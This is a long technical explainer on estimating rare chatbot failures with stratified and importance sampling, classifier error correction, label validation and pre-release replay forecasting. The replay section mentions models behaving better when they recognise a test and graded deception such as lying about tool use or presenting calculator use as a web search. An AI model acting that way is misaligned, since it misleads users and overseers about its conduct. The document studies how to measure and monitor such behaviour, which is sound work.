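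Suppose the platform's screen catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations. It flags about 20,100 conversations, 88 of them real failures, and misses 22 failures among the other 3.99 million. Reading 5,000 conversations from each group finds about 22 failures on average, twice as many as the even split between heavy and light users. But the standard error of the estimated total is 134, compared with 94 for that split. This is because each of the 22 missed failures has a weight of about 800, and they outnumber the failures among light users. A design that finds more failures can therefore estimate their number less precisely if it leaves more of them in the thinly sampled group.

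Dividing the conversations by both heavy or light use and screen result greatly reduces the standard error. If the screen works equally well for heavy and light users, the huge group of unflagged light-user conversations contains only two failures, and applying Neyman's formula to all four groups lowers the standard error to about 43. The formula would assign nearly two-thirds of the reading to the unflagged light-user group, where the reviewers would almost certainly find no failures.

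An evaluator who read only flagged conversations would get an estimate near 88 with a small standard error. If the screen caught 40% of failures instead of 80%, the estimate would be near 44 and would look just as precise. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues has a mild form of this problem, because the stronger model graded only the conversations the screen let through. Correcting for the roughly 10% of relevant conversations that the screen lost would raise the published 0.076% to about 0.084%. But the 10% covers all moderate and severe categories, so the loss among severe cases may have been larger or smaller. The study also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the rates don't cover those.

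Measuring what a screen misses takes more reading than people expect. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a review of AI test transcripts in which researchers aimed to sample 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They still struggled to find 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many the scanner caught had wide margins of error.

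### Following the same heavy users

All these designs take a fresh sample each week. A cohort follows the same people instead, which shows whether someone's conversations are getting worse. It also lets the provider compare each person's conversations before and after a change to the model.

The cohort must start as a random sample of heavy users to support an estimate for all of them. Suppose the evaluator draws 500 of the platform's 10,000 heavy users, each with a weight of 20, and reads all their conversations for four weeks. That uses the same budget of 10,000 conversations and finds about 20 failures, which gives an estimate of 20 × 20 / 4 = 100 a week. If failures are independent, the standard error is about 22, the same as for 10,000 fresh heavy-user conversations spread over the four weeks. The cohort's standard error is larger if some people are persistently at higher risk. So using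 a cohort doesn't improve precision, and it provides no information about light users.

Phang and colleagues used a rolling cohort that admitted each day's 1,000 heaviest voice users. Because the cohort included everyone who reached that threshold and nobody else, it describes those users completely but cannot represent people just below it. The random comparison group has to cover everyone else.

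Cohorts also lose users. Someone who deletes the app after a terrible reply looks the same in telemetry as someone who lost interest, and treating everyone who leaves as unharmed would make the model look safer over time. New heavy users keep appearing, so the evaluator should add a random sample of them about once a month.

### One light user's failure counts as 792

Under the even split, only about one sample in 80 contains a failure among its 5,000 light-user conversations. In the rest, the estimate comes entirely from heavy users and is around 100, slightly below the truth. When a light-user failure does appear, that single conversation adds 792 and raises the estimate to almost 900. The estimate is correct on average and its standard error is 94, but hardly any sample gives the kind of result an evaluator would expect from those two numbers. One light-user failure in a week's sample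 would make failures appear to have risen ninefold since the week before.

Risk scores can create a worse version of the same problem. A score built on emotional language will be low for someone who asks calmly about medication doses, which gives that conversation a small chance of selection. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 and the conversation is selected, it counts as 100,000 conversations. Far more often it isn't selected, and the evaluator sees a low estimate with a small standard error, because the calculation uses only the conversations in the sample. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the sample contains more failures than before.

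Pinterest's simulations seem to suggest otherwise. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average and the confidence interval became 63% wider. But they degraded the score for all violations alike and did not simulate a type of violation that it consistently missed, which is the more worrying possibility for quiet conversations about suicide.

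The usual warning sign for troublesome weights is the effective sample size of the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of conversations read. For the even split it is about 5,100, roughly half the number read. The even split still improves the estimate, because a simple random sample would need about 49,000 conversations to match its standard error of 94.

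This happens because Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, as *balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting surveys, points out. Here they are closely related because the evaluator gave small weights to the conversations most likely to contain failures. The measure can also err in the other direction. In Pinterest's simulation, it stayed roughly flat while the failing risk score made the estimates less precise. It is useful for catching extreme weights, as at $\gamma=4$, when it fell to about 1% of the sample. To compare designs, the evaluator should calculate the standard error and count the failures in the sample.

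Weighting cannot correct for leaving a stratum out of the sample. If the evaluator reads only heavy users' conversations, $\pi_i$ is zero for light users, and the estimate would be about 100 whether light users had encountered 10 failures or 10,000.

### Floors, caps and intervals

The simplest protection is a minimum sampling rate for every conversation. If each has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, no weight can exceed 1,000. On the platform, meeting this minimum means light-user conversations take up about 4,000 of the 10,000. *Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2026) adds such a minimum to Neyman's problem as a lower bound on each stratum's sample.

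The floor has to hold within each group. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), on auditing automatic ratings of customer service, warns that a healthy average audit rate can hide segments that nobody checks. It also recommends recording each item's selection probability at the time of the decision. Without that record, nobody can weight the sample back correctly later, especially if the risk score has changed.

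Capping the weights is more tempting but more dangerous, because it helps only if failures among light users are rare, and the evaluator can't tell from such a small sample whether they are. Suppose the evaluator cuts the light users' weight from 792 to 100. The average estimate falls only from 110 to about 101, and the typical error, counting both bias and random variation, drops from 94 to about 35. But if light users had 100 failures instead of 10, the capped estimate would average about 113 when the truth was 200.

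*Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) gives the general rule that the possible bias depends on how much of the weight lies beyond the caps. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* (2022), a paper on comparing medical trials, adds that a lower cap also changes which population the estimate describes. With a cap of 100, each light user's conversation counts for about an eighth of what it should, so the result describes a platform with far fewer light users.

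Automatic rules for choosing a cap may not help. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) sets the cap so that no item has more than a tenth of the total weight. In the even split, each light-user conversation has about 0.02% of the total, so that rule would change nothing, even though one failure among these conversations could determine the whole estimate. An evaluator who caps the weights should report the uncapped result next to the capped one.

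With counts this rare, the usual interval of the estimate plus or minus two standard errors would run below zero, so it is better to treat the strata separately. If the even split finds 10 failures in 5,000 heavy-user conversations, an exact 95% interval for the count runs from about 4.8 to 18.4, or 48 to 184 failures a week. If it finds none in 5,000 light-user conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2,400 failures a week, compared with 1,200 from the random sample. Reading more heavy-user conversations therefore produces a useful estimate for heavy users but doubles the number of light-user failures that the evaluator cannot exclude.

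Facebook met the same difficulty with posts. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, dealt with rules that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 posts broke. Reviewers labeled about 1,000 posts a day for each rule, and on many days found no violations. The company's earlier method, resampling the labeled posts, gave estimates that were too low on such days. The new one sorts posts into $K$ groups by risk score and gives each group's violation rate a starting distribution, a Beta with both parameters equal to $1/K$. If reviewers find $n_k^+$ violations and $n_k^-$ harmless posts in group $k$, the updated distribution is

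$$p_k\sim\text{Beta}\!\left(\tfrac1K+n_k^+,\ \tfrac1K+n_k^-\right).$$

The company then combines the groups, weighting each by its size, and reports the upper end of the range. In tests, the true value stayed within these upper limits much more reliably than within those from resampling.

On the platform, with heavy and light users as the two groups and the same sample results, the method gives a central estimate of about 500 failures a week and an upper limit of about 1,600. Nearly 400 of the 500 come from light users, even though reviewers found no failures in that group, because the method's starting assumption acts like half a failure already seen there. The upper limit is reasonable as a cautious bound, but 500 is a poor estimate of the likely number because it depends mostly on the choice of formula.

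Pooling several weeks is a simpler improvement. Four clean weeks of the even split would cover 20,000 light-user conversations and lower the limit from 2,400 to about 600 a week, if the model stayed the same. Torabi and colleagues pool at most 30 days because longer periods could average out a real rise.

### Stratified importance sampling for monitoring classifiers

Stratification and importance sampling can work together. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, study the combination at Amazon for a related task: estimating how often a deployed classifier is wrong when people can check only a few of its decisions. They divide the items into strata, give each stratum a share of the sample equal to its share $w_j$ of the items, and favor risky items within each. The estimated error rate is

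$$\hat{\epsilon}=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k=1}^{n_j} z_{jk}\,\frac{p_j(x_{jk})}{q_j(x_{jk})},$$

where $z_{jk}$ is 1 if the classifier got item $x_{jk}$ wrong, and $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the plain and the risk-favoring chances of drawing it within stratum $j$. The estimate is unbiased if the draws are independent, the weighted results have finite variance and $q_j$ is above zero for every item in the stratum.

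They tested the method on six datasets and measured its efficiency relative to simple random sampling. An efficiency of 6 means one-sixth the squared error for the same number of labels, or the same accuracy with about one-sixth of the labels.

| Data | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Stratified only | Importance only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
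| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The main benefit of combining strata with importance sampling is that strata can compensate for a misleading risk score. On the breast cancer data, such a score made importance sampling slightly worse than random sampling, and adding strata more than made up the difference. On a smaller set of handwritten digits with 80 labels, however, the combination had an efficiency of only 2.20, compared with 3.44 for importance sampling alone. Adaptive methods, which adjust the sampling as labels come in, outperformed the combination on MNIST, reaching 12.82 with 1,400 labels against 9.27.

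Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also prove exactly when the combination beats each method alone. The conditions depend on how errors are spread within and between strata, so an evaluator can't check them before labelling anything.

The algebra applies unchanged to chat logs, but the gains may differ in size. The lowest error rate in the tests, 0.44%, is about 160 times the platform's rate of failed conversations. A classifier's uncertainty is also a natural way to predict its mistakes, but a chatbot can confirm a delusion fluently, so the evaluator needs a separate risk score, whose quality is unknown. Conversations are also grouped by person, unlike images of digits.

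The proportional split suits this setting least. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro choose it because Neyman's formula needs variances that nobody knows without labels. On the platform, it would allot only 125 conversations to heavy users, and the evaluator would have to rely entirely on the risk score to find their failures. Since even a rough guess at the variances gets most of the benefit of Neyman's split, a chatbot evaluator would do better to give heavy users a much larger share and use the risk score inside each stratum.

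### Design weights are not value weights

A design weight describes how the evaluator drew the sample. A value weight expresses how much a harm matters, for example that a failure with a suicidal child should count five times as much as the same failure with an adult. If $v_i$ is the value weight, the weighted total of harm is

$$\hat{H}=\sum_{i\in s}\frac{v_i\,y_i}{\pi_i},$$

and the two factors have to stay in separate columns of the data.

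Sampling weights are easy to confuse with ethical weights, because both seem to give heavy users their due. But thinking that failures among heavy users deserve extra attention is not a reason to leave the oversampled data uncorrected. With the even split, the raw failure rate would be 10 in 10,000, about 36 times the true rate. Treating that as an ethical adjustment would mean that a heavy user's failure matters 79 times as much as a light user's, since that is the ratio of their sampling rates. With Neyman's split the ratio would have been 28, and how much a person's suffering matters should not depend on how a reviewer budgets their reading.

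The opposite confusion is also possible. An evaluator who caps the light users' weight at 100 to steady the estimate is in effect counting their failures an eighth as much. Anyone who believes those failures matter less should say so and defend it as a value weight, so that people who disagree can find the number and change it.

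## Labelling rare harm without being misled by the classifier

The sampling designs so far assume that readers recognize every serious failure. In practice, a language model does most of the reading, partly because of the volume. At one minute each, the 36 million classifications in the OpenAI and MIT study would take a person about 300 working years. The other reason is privacy, as it was for Phang and colleagues.

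A model used this way is a classifier, and it can miss true cases or flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. When true cases are rare, a small loss of specificity distorts the measured rate much more than a small loss of sensitivity, because nearly all the cases are harmless.

### A 99% accurate classifier at 0.07% prevalence

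OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the rate is the same among the fictional platform's million users, and a classifier has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| Users without signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| All users | 10,686 | 989,314 | 1,000,000 |

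The classifier flags 1.07% of users, about 15 times the true share. Its precision, the share of flagged users who are true cases, is only about 6.5%. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a classifier that flagged nobody would classify 99.93% of users correctly.

OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote to its estimates, writing that "we have to tolerate some false positives" to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test with 99% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. OpenAI did not publish the error rates of its own system, so outsiders can't tell how much they affect the 0.07% estimate.

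A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true cases. In the study of 19 users' chat logs, the labelling model scored each message from 0 to 10. Moore and colleagues required a 7 for most codes but a 9 for those concerning self-harm and violence, to make the flags more precise. Their 69 confirmed suicidal messages are therefore probably an undercount. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that some content that should have been blocked in live use got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

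### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows the two error rates, they can work back from the flagged share to the true one. Let $\pi$ be the true prevalence, $p$ the share flagged, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The flagged share combines true and false alarms:

$$p=\pi\,Se+(1-\pi)(1-Sp).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

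$$\hat\pi=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

With the numbers above, it is $(0.010686-0.01)/0.98$, which is 0.07%, as it should be.

Now suppose that the evaluator assumes 99% specificity but the classifier's real specificity is 99.5%. It flags only 0.569% of users, and the correction gives

$$\hat\pi=\frac{0.00569+0.99-1}{0.98}\approx-0.44\%,$$

or about minus 4,400 people. If the real specificity were 98.5%, the same formula would give 0.58%, eight times the truth. That error is more dangerous because 0.58% looks plausible, while a negative number at least reveals that something is wrong. Some researchers set negative results to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does (*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of scientific papers). For a chatbot, that would turn a warning about the classifier into a report that no users were affected.

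*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for language models that grade other models. Its main advantage is that sensitivity and specificity can carry over from a validation set full of harmful cases to traffic where harm is rare, as long as the classifier is as accurate on harmful cases, and on harmless ones, in the traffic as in the validation set. Precision doesn't carry over, because it depends on how common harm is. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that a language model labelled chatbot messages endorsing delusions with 75% precision and 82% sensitivity. If a fifth of the validation messages endorsed delusions, those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. In traffic where one message in 1,000 endorses a delusion, the same classifier's precision would be about 1%.

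Estimating specificity accurately enough to measure a prevalence of 0.07% to within half its value would require human labels for about 320,000 harmless users. Hand-labelling a random sample of 22,000 users would give the same margin without a classifier. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected classifier beats hand-labelling the same number of random items. At 99% sensitivity and specificity, it does so only when the prevalence is above about 1%.

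The classifier is still useful for choosing what people should read, as in two-phase sampling. With the same 22,000 labels, people could check all 10,686 flagged users and a random 11,314 of the others. This would reduce the standard error from about 178 users to 25. The random sample would probably include none of the seven users the classifier missed, and finding none in a sample of that size would still be consistent with up to about 260 missed users. Even so, that limit is much tighter than any the correction could provide with so few labels.

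No correction helps if the classifier flags nothing, because there is nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a batch where this happened with the automatic judge. The paper also warns that although its judge caught about a fifth of failure patterns, it did not necessarily catch a fifth of the individual turns that failed.

### False flags in long conversations

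Many systems flag a whole conversation if they flag any message in it, so false alarms accumulate over a long conversation as they do over a heavy user's week. If each harmless message independently has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, such a system flags 0.3% of harmless three-message chats and 33% of harmless 400-message ones. On the platform, a classifier that had the same error rate and read only the model's replies would flag 3.9% of heavy users' conversations and 0.25% of light users', even if the model never failed.

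Phang and colleagues recognized the problem and tested an adjustment in an appendix. Suppose that a standard conversation has at least $K$ messages, and that the classifier flags $m$ of the $N$ messages in a longer one. Instead of scoring the conversation 1 for any flag, they gave it

$$1-\binom{N-m}{K}\bigg/\binom{N}{K}.$$

A conversation's adjusted score is the chance that $K$ messages drawn at random from it would include at least one flagged message. If $K$ is 3, a single flag in a 400-message chat scores 0.75% instead of 100%. If false flags are independent and occur in 0.1% of messages, a harmless 400-message chat scores 0.3% on average, the same as a three-message chat, so the adjustment removes the length bias.

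In the 28-day trial, the adjusted scores varied with level of use in much the same way as the raw scores, but were relatively lower for the heaviest users. The main analysis of ChatGPT traffic was less exposed to this bias because the classifier processed each whole conversation at once.

The adjustment suits affective cues, where the question is how much of a conversation is emotional, but not serious failures. One reply that encourages suicide also scores 0.75% if the other 399 messages are harmless, but those messages don't make it less serious. For such failures, it is better to keep the any-message rule, have people check the flagged messages and count only the conversations with a confirmed failure.

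### Harm spread over many messages

A classifier that reads messages one at a time can also miss harm that no single message contains. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do You Feel Comfortable?* that repeated emotional reinforcement can gradually increase a user's distress without any toxic language for a filter to detect. Their detector, GAUGE, instead measures how a model's output shifts the emotional state of the dialogue.

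In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to test how much the spread of warning signs matters. In more than 7,400 conversations with six models, she presented the same five warning signs either in one message or scattered across the conversation. The gap was relatively small for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, which met the safeguarding standards in 68–97% of conversations when the signs were in one message and 59–87% when they were scattered. Peart tested chatbots, not classifiers, but a classifier that sees only one message has even less to go on than a chatbot that sees the whole conversation.

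The obvious remedy is to label whole conversations. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) found almost perfect agreement between its detection system and human annotators on whether a conversation contained risk, but less agreement on the turn where the risk first appeared. The exact turn may not matter if the evaluator is counting conversations. But language models tend to perform worse on longer text, so whole-conversation labels need to be validated separately on long conversations.

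The classifier should also read more than the end of a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) sorted simulated conversations by how the chatbot's concerning behavior changed over time. In one group it rose and then declined, so a classifier that read only the last few replies could label a conversation as safe even if it had been dangerous in the middle.

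When harm spans several chats, OpenAI's safety summaries could give the classifier context from the earlier ones. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factuality, so a labeller that relied on them would carry their errors into its labels.

### Checking the labels against people

A good validation figure can leave a lot untested. In Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that their screening model kept almost 90% of relevant conversations, but they checked it only against a stronger model's labels, so the figure excludes anything both models missed. They also ran the test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, which were a different mix from those in the main study. The screen removed 78% of the rated conversations but 93% of those in the main study.

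To check the stronger model, one person labelled 50 English conversations on seven scales. The model matched the person's severity level exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure counts a moderate case labelled severe as a success, so it is weak evidence for the study's best-known number, the share of severe cases. A sample of 50 is also too small to rule out that the model wrongly marks 0.5% of conversations as severe for distorted beliefs. About 110,000 conversations passed screening, so that error rate would produce about 550 false cases, nearly half of the 1,140 reported.

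Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies in difficult mental health conversations agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half of the replies were undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If only a fifth were undesirable, kappa would be between about 0.09 and 0.28.

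In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found even less agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from language models, and their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one said they put safety first, another said they put keeping the person engaged first, and the third said they gave more weight to culture. More training on the same rating guide might not remove such differences.

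*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. A language model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians used a 30-item form with fairly concrete criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts. They had also trained together and worked for the same company, which may have made them more alike than clinicians in general. High agreement shows that people can apply a definition consistently, but the definition could still leave out something important.

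An evaluator should therefore define a serious failure by features a reader can point to in the transcript. Where experts still disagree on principle, the evaluator can report two rates, one counting the cases that most experts judge to be serious failures and the other counting the cases that at least one expert does.

A classifier can still have high specificity when clinicians disagree on hard cases, because nearly all traffic consists of recipes, code and homework, on which they would rarely disagree. Their disagreement mainly affects how many true cases there are and what share of them the classifier catches.

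### Detecting risk factors in the model's replies

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (November 2026), Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues propose avoiding part of this problem by looking for eight chatbot behaviors that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm, instead of labelling harm itself. In four of them, the chatbot claims a humanlike trait: consciousness, human experience, a body or emotions. In the other four, it encourages attachment, presents itself as a replacement for people, promises unconditional agreement or helps to violate someone's privacy.

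Examples of harmful behavior are scarce in ordinary chats, so the researchers generated them. They wrote a definition of each behavior, had a model turn it into test conversations and collected 47,062 replies from several chatbots. A language model judged each reply three times for each behavior, and the majority vote became the label. One human annotator supplied 2,959 labels for comparison, and 92.4% of them matched the model's.

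The best detector was a cascade in which a simple statistical model first flags suspicious replies and a language model then confirms or rejects each flag. On held-out replies with human labels, the cascade's precision was 0.86 and its sensitivity 0.76, averaged over the eight behaviors. It needed 73% fewer calls to the language model than having that model judge every reply, and about 97% fewer on ordinary conversations from WildChat.

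The detectors' performance varied on other data. People confirmed 96.6% of the cascade's flags in a small set of replies from the delusion logs, but an estimated 76.3% in conversations from the companion app Replika. On WildChat, the paper reports a flag rate of 1.5% for the cascade and 0.4% for the language model alone. The cascade flags only what the language model confirms, so its rate can't be the higher one if both used the same judgments. The two figures may have been swapped.

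Flags also clustered. In the larger set of delusion logs, a reply that followed a flagged one was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the same behavior, depending on the behavior. This supports tracking a conversation over time. It also means the 33% calculated for harmless 400-message chats may be too high, because clustered false flags affect fewer conversations.

Akpinar and colleagues warn that calibration "should not be assumed to transfer unchanged to deployment traffic". If a harm classifier is calibrated, half of the items it scores at 50% are harmful. Suppose this holds on a test set where half of all items are harmful. In traffic where one item in 1,000 is harmful, and harmful and harmless items otherwise look the same as in the test set, only about 0.1% of the items with that score would be harmful. A threshold chosen on the test set would then produce mostly false alarms.

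To protect privacy, the researchers suggest validating on synthetic and outside data instead of routinely having people read users' conversations. But their own warning implies that such data can't establish error rates on live traffic. An evaluator who wants to publish a rate will need people to read at least a small sample of real conversations, preferably from users who have consented.

The flags are better suited to deciding which conversations to sample more heavily than to counting serious failures. Even a perfect detector of these eight behaviors would flag a companion app for saying that it missed the user, which can be harmless, and would not flag a reply that gives instructions for self-harm but shows none of the eight.

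### Role-play, euphemism and other languages

Role-play can lead a classifier to flag harmless fiction or miss real harm. In the Replika conversations, Microsoft's language-model judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. About 77% of the flagged replies contained stage directions between asterisks, compared with 25% of the others, so the judge may have classified fictional actions as literal claims. But instructing a classifier to ignore fiction, as Phang and colleagues did, could make it miss cases like the chat-log user whose story turned into a delusion. A reviewer should read role-play conversations as a separate group and check whether the user still treats them as fiction.

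Euphemism mostly causes classifiers to miss harm. A teenager may write "unalive" to avoid a filter, or say that nobody will have to worry about them after Friday. Phang and colleagues also allowed their classifiers to answer "no" when a message was too short to judge, which is sensible for "ok thanks" but risky for "goodbye then". Validation cases should include indirect and very short messages, and people who know how the group in question writes should help label them.

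Many published checks cover only English. Phang and colleagues analyzed only English conversations, and Sharma and colleagues used only English ones to compare their classifier with a person. Suppose that a quarter of the platform's users write in other languages, and that the classifier wrongly flags 2% of them but only 1% of users who write in English. A correction based on the English rate would put prevalence at about 0.33% when the true figure is 0.07%.

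### Validating and correcting by stratum

Error rates can differ between heavy and light users for all these reasons, so a single correction for both can be badly wrong. In the example where false flags alone affect 3.9% of heavy users' conversations and 0.25% of light users', the platform average is about 0.30%. Subtracting that average from each group's flag rate gives an estimate of about 1,800 failures among heavy users and minus 1,800 among light users, when neither group had any. These errors cancel in the platform's total, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

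Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real example when comparing two models' answers to test questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Using the same correction for both models in that subject could make the better one appear worse, with high statistical confidence. An evaluator comparing an old chatbot with its replacement faces the same risk and should validate the classifier on both.

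The following procedure deals with most of these problems.

1. Validate within each stratum. Draw flagged and unflagged conversations at random from heavy and light users separately. Include enough long threads, role-play and non-English chats to see whether the classifier does worse on them. People should label the conversations without seeing the classifier's answer.

2. Have two people independently label a random share of the unflagged conversations. This finds the classifier's misses, and the second reader guards against human false alarms, which design weights multiply. If a reader wrongly sees a failure in one harmless conversation in 1,000, then 5,000 light-user conversations with a weight of 792 would produce nearly 4,000 imaginary failures. Requiring two readers to agree would cut that to about four if their mistakes were independent. Similar training can give readers similar blind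 spots, so a third person should settle disagreements and recheck some cases on which the first two agreed.

3. Estimate each stratum separately, then add the results. When failures are as rare as on the platform, use the human labels and their design weights for the estimate, and let the classifier only guide the sampling. Reserve the Rogan-Gladen correction for more common behaviors whose error rates people have measured in that stratum.

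4. Carry the label error into the final interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* offers a workable method, which for a chatbot would mean resampling users, drawing new values of sensitivity and specificity from the range the validation data allow, and recalculating the rate thousands of times. If the validation set contains no false alarms, this draw would treat specificity as exactly 100%. Lee and colleagues avoid that by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each validation count.

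The last step can change the result substantially. Suppose the classifier flags 1.07% of the platform's million users, and validation on 1,000 harmless users found ten false alarms. If the evaluator ignores the uncertainty in specificity, the corrected estimate is 0.07%, give or take 0.02 percentage points. Including that uncertainty widens the margin to about 0.63 points. Most of the range below the estimate is then negative, so the evaluator should report only that prevalence is probably below 0.7%.

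## Forecasting rare failures by replaying real traffic

The methods so far measure a model that people already use, but a provider about to release a new model has no telemetry from it. Deliberately difficult test prompts can show that the model can fail, but not how often it will, because ordinary users rarely write such prompts. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method to address this, called deployment simulation, which takes real conversations with the old model and has the new model write the next reply.

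### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, with the same chance for every eligible message. Keep the conversation up to that message and discard whatever came after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
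4. Have a language model grade every new reply against each tracked category. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on live traffic and compare.

Because the first step samples messages, heavy users count in proportion to the replies they receive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the procedure slightly differently, as regenerating the final reply in a broadly representative set of conversations. If OpenAI sampled whole conversations for that model, heavy users would count for much less.

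Replayed conversations also don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was an evaluation. It answered yes for 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, but for at least 98.9% of the items in every conventional test they tried. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test would therefore have little chance to do so in a replay.

### How accurate the forecasts were

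The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about using a tool.

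Williams and colleagues first checked whether the replay predicted if live rates would rise or fall. They compared it with "Challenging Prompts", a test set that OpenAI builds from real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The set covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Across three changes of model, the live rate in those categories rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 13 times. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%) and the test set in 7 (54%).

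Three of the test set's six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test set predicted no change. Without extremism, the replay still does better, scoring 9 out of 10 to the test set's 7, but the test set's score no longer looks close to chance.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but almost any sensible guess will correlate with the live rates because some categories are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, reusing GPT-5.2's live rates as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87.

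For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories than the simple guess that rates would stay the same as last time, and its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that the categories with large changes matter most, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The average score depends mainly on common misbehavior, such as inventing facts, so it is weak evidence for or against the replay's accuracy in the rarest categories.

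The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the live product. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is also the method's best success at finding a new behavior. An audit of replayed traffic, done after the fact, showed that the method would have caught it before release.

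The team made only some of its GPT-5.4 forecasts before release. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, improved the replay software after the launch, and registered a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. After seeing the results, it corrected two errors in the comparison figures. Both corrections made the replay look worse, which counts in the team's favor, but the finding that the replay beat the test set is no longer a clean confirmation of a registered prediction.

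OpenAI continues to use the method. The GPT-5.5 card includes forecasts made with it but describes the process as "still experimental" and sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists the method among the company's current approaches.

### Emotional reliance, delusions and self-harm

Three of the 20 categories are close to what this kind of review looks for. "Emotional reliance" covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the model, "mental health" covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "self-harm" covers replies that give unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

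| | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

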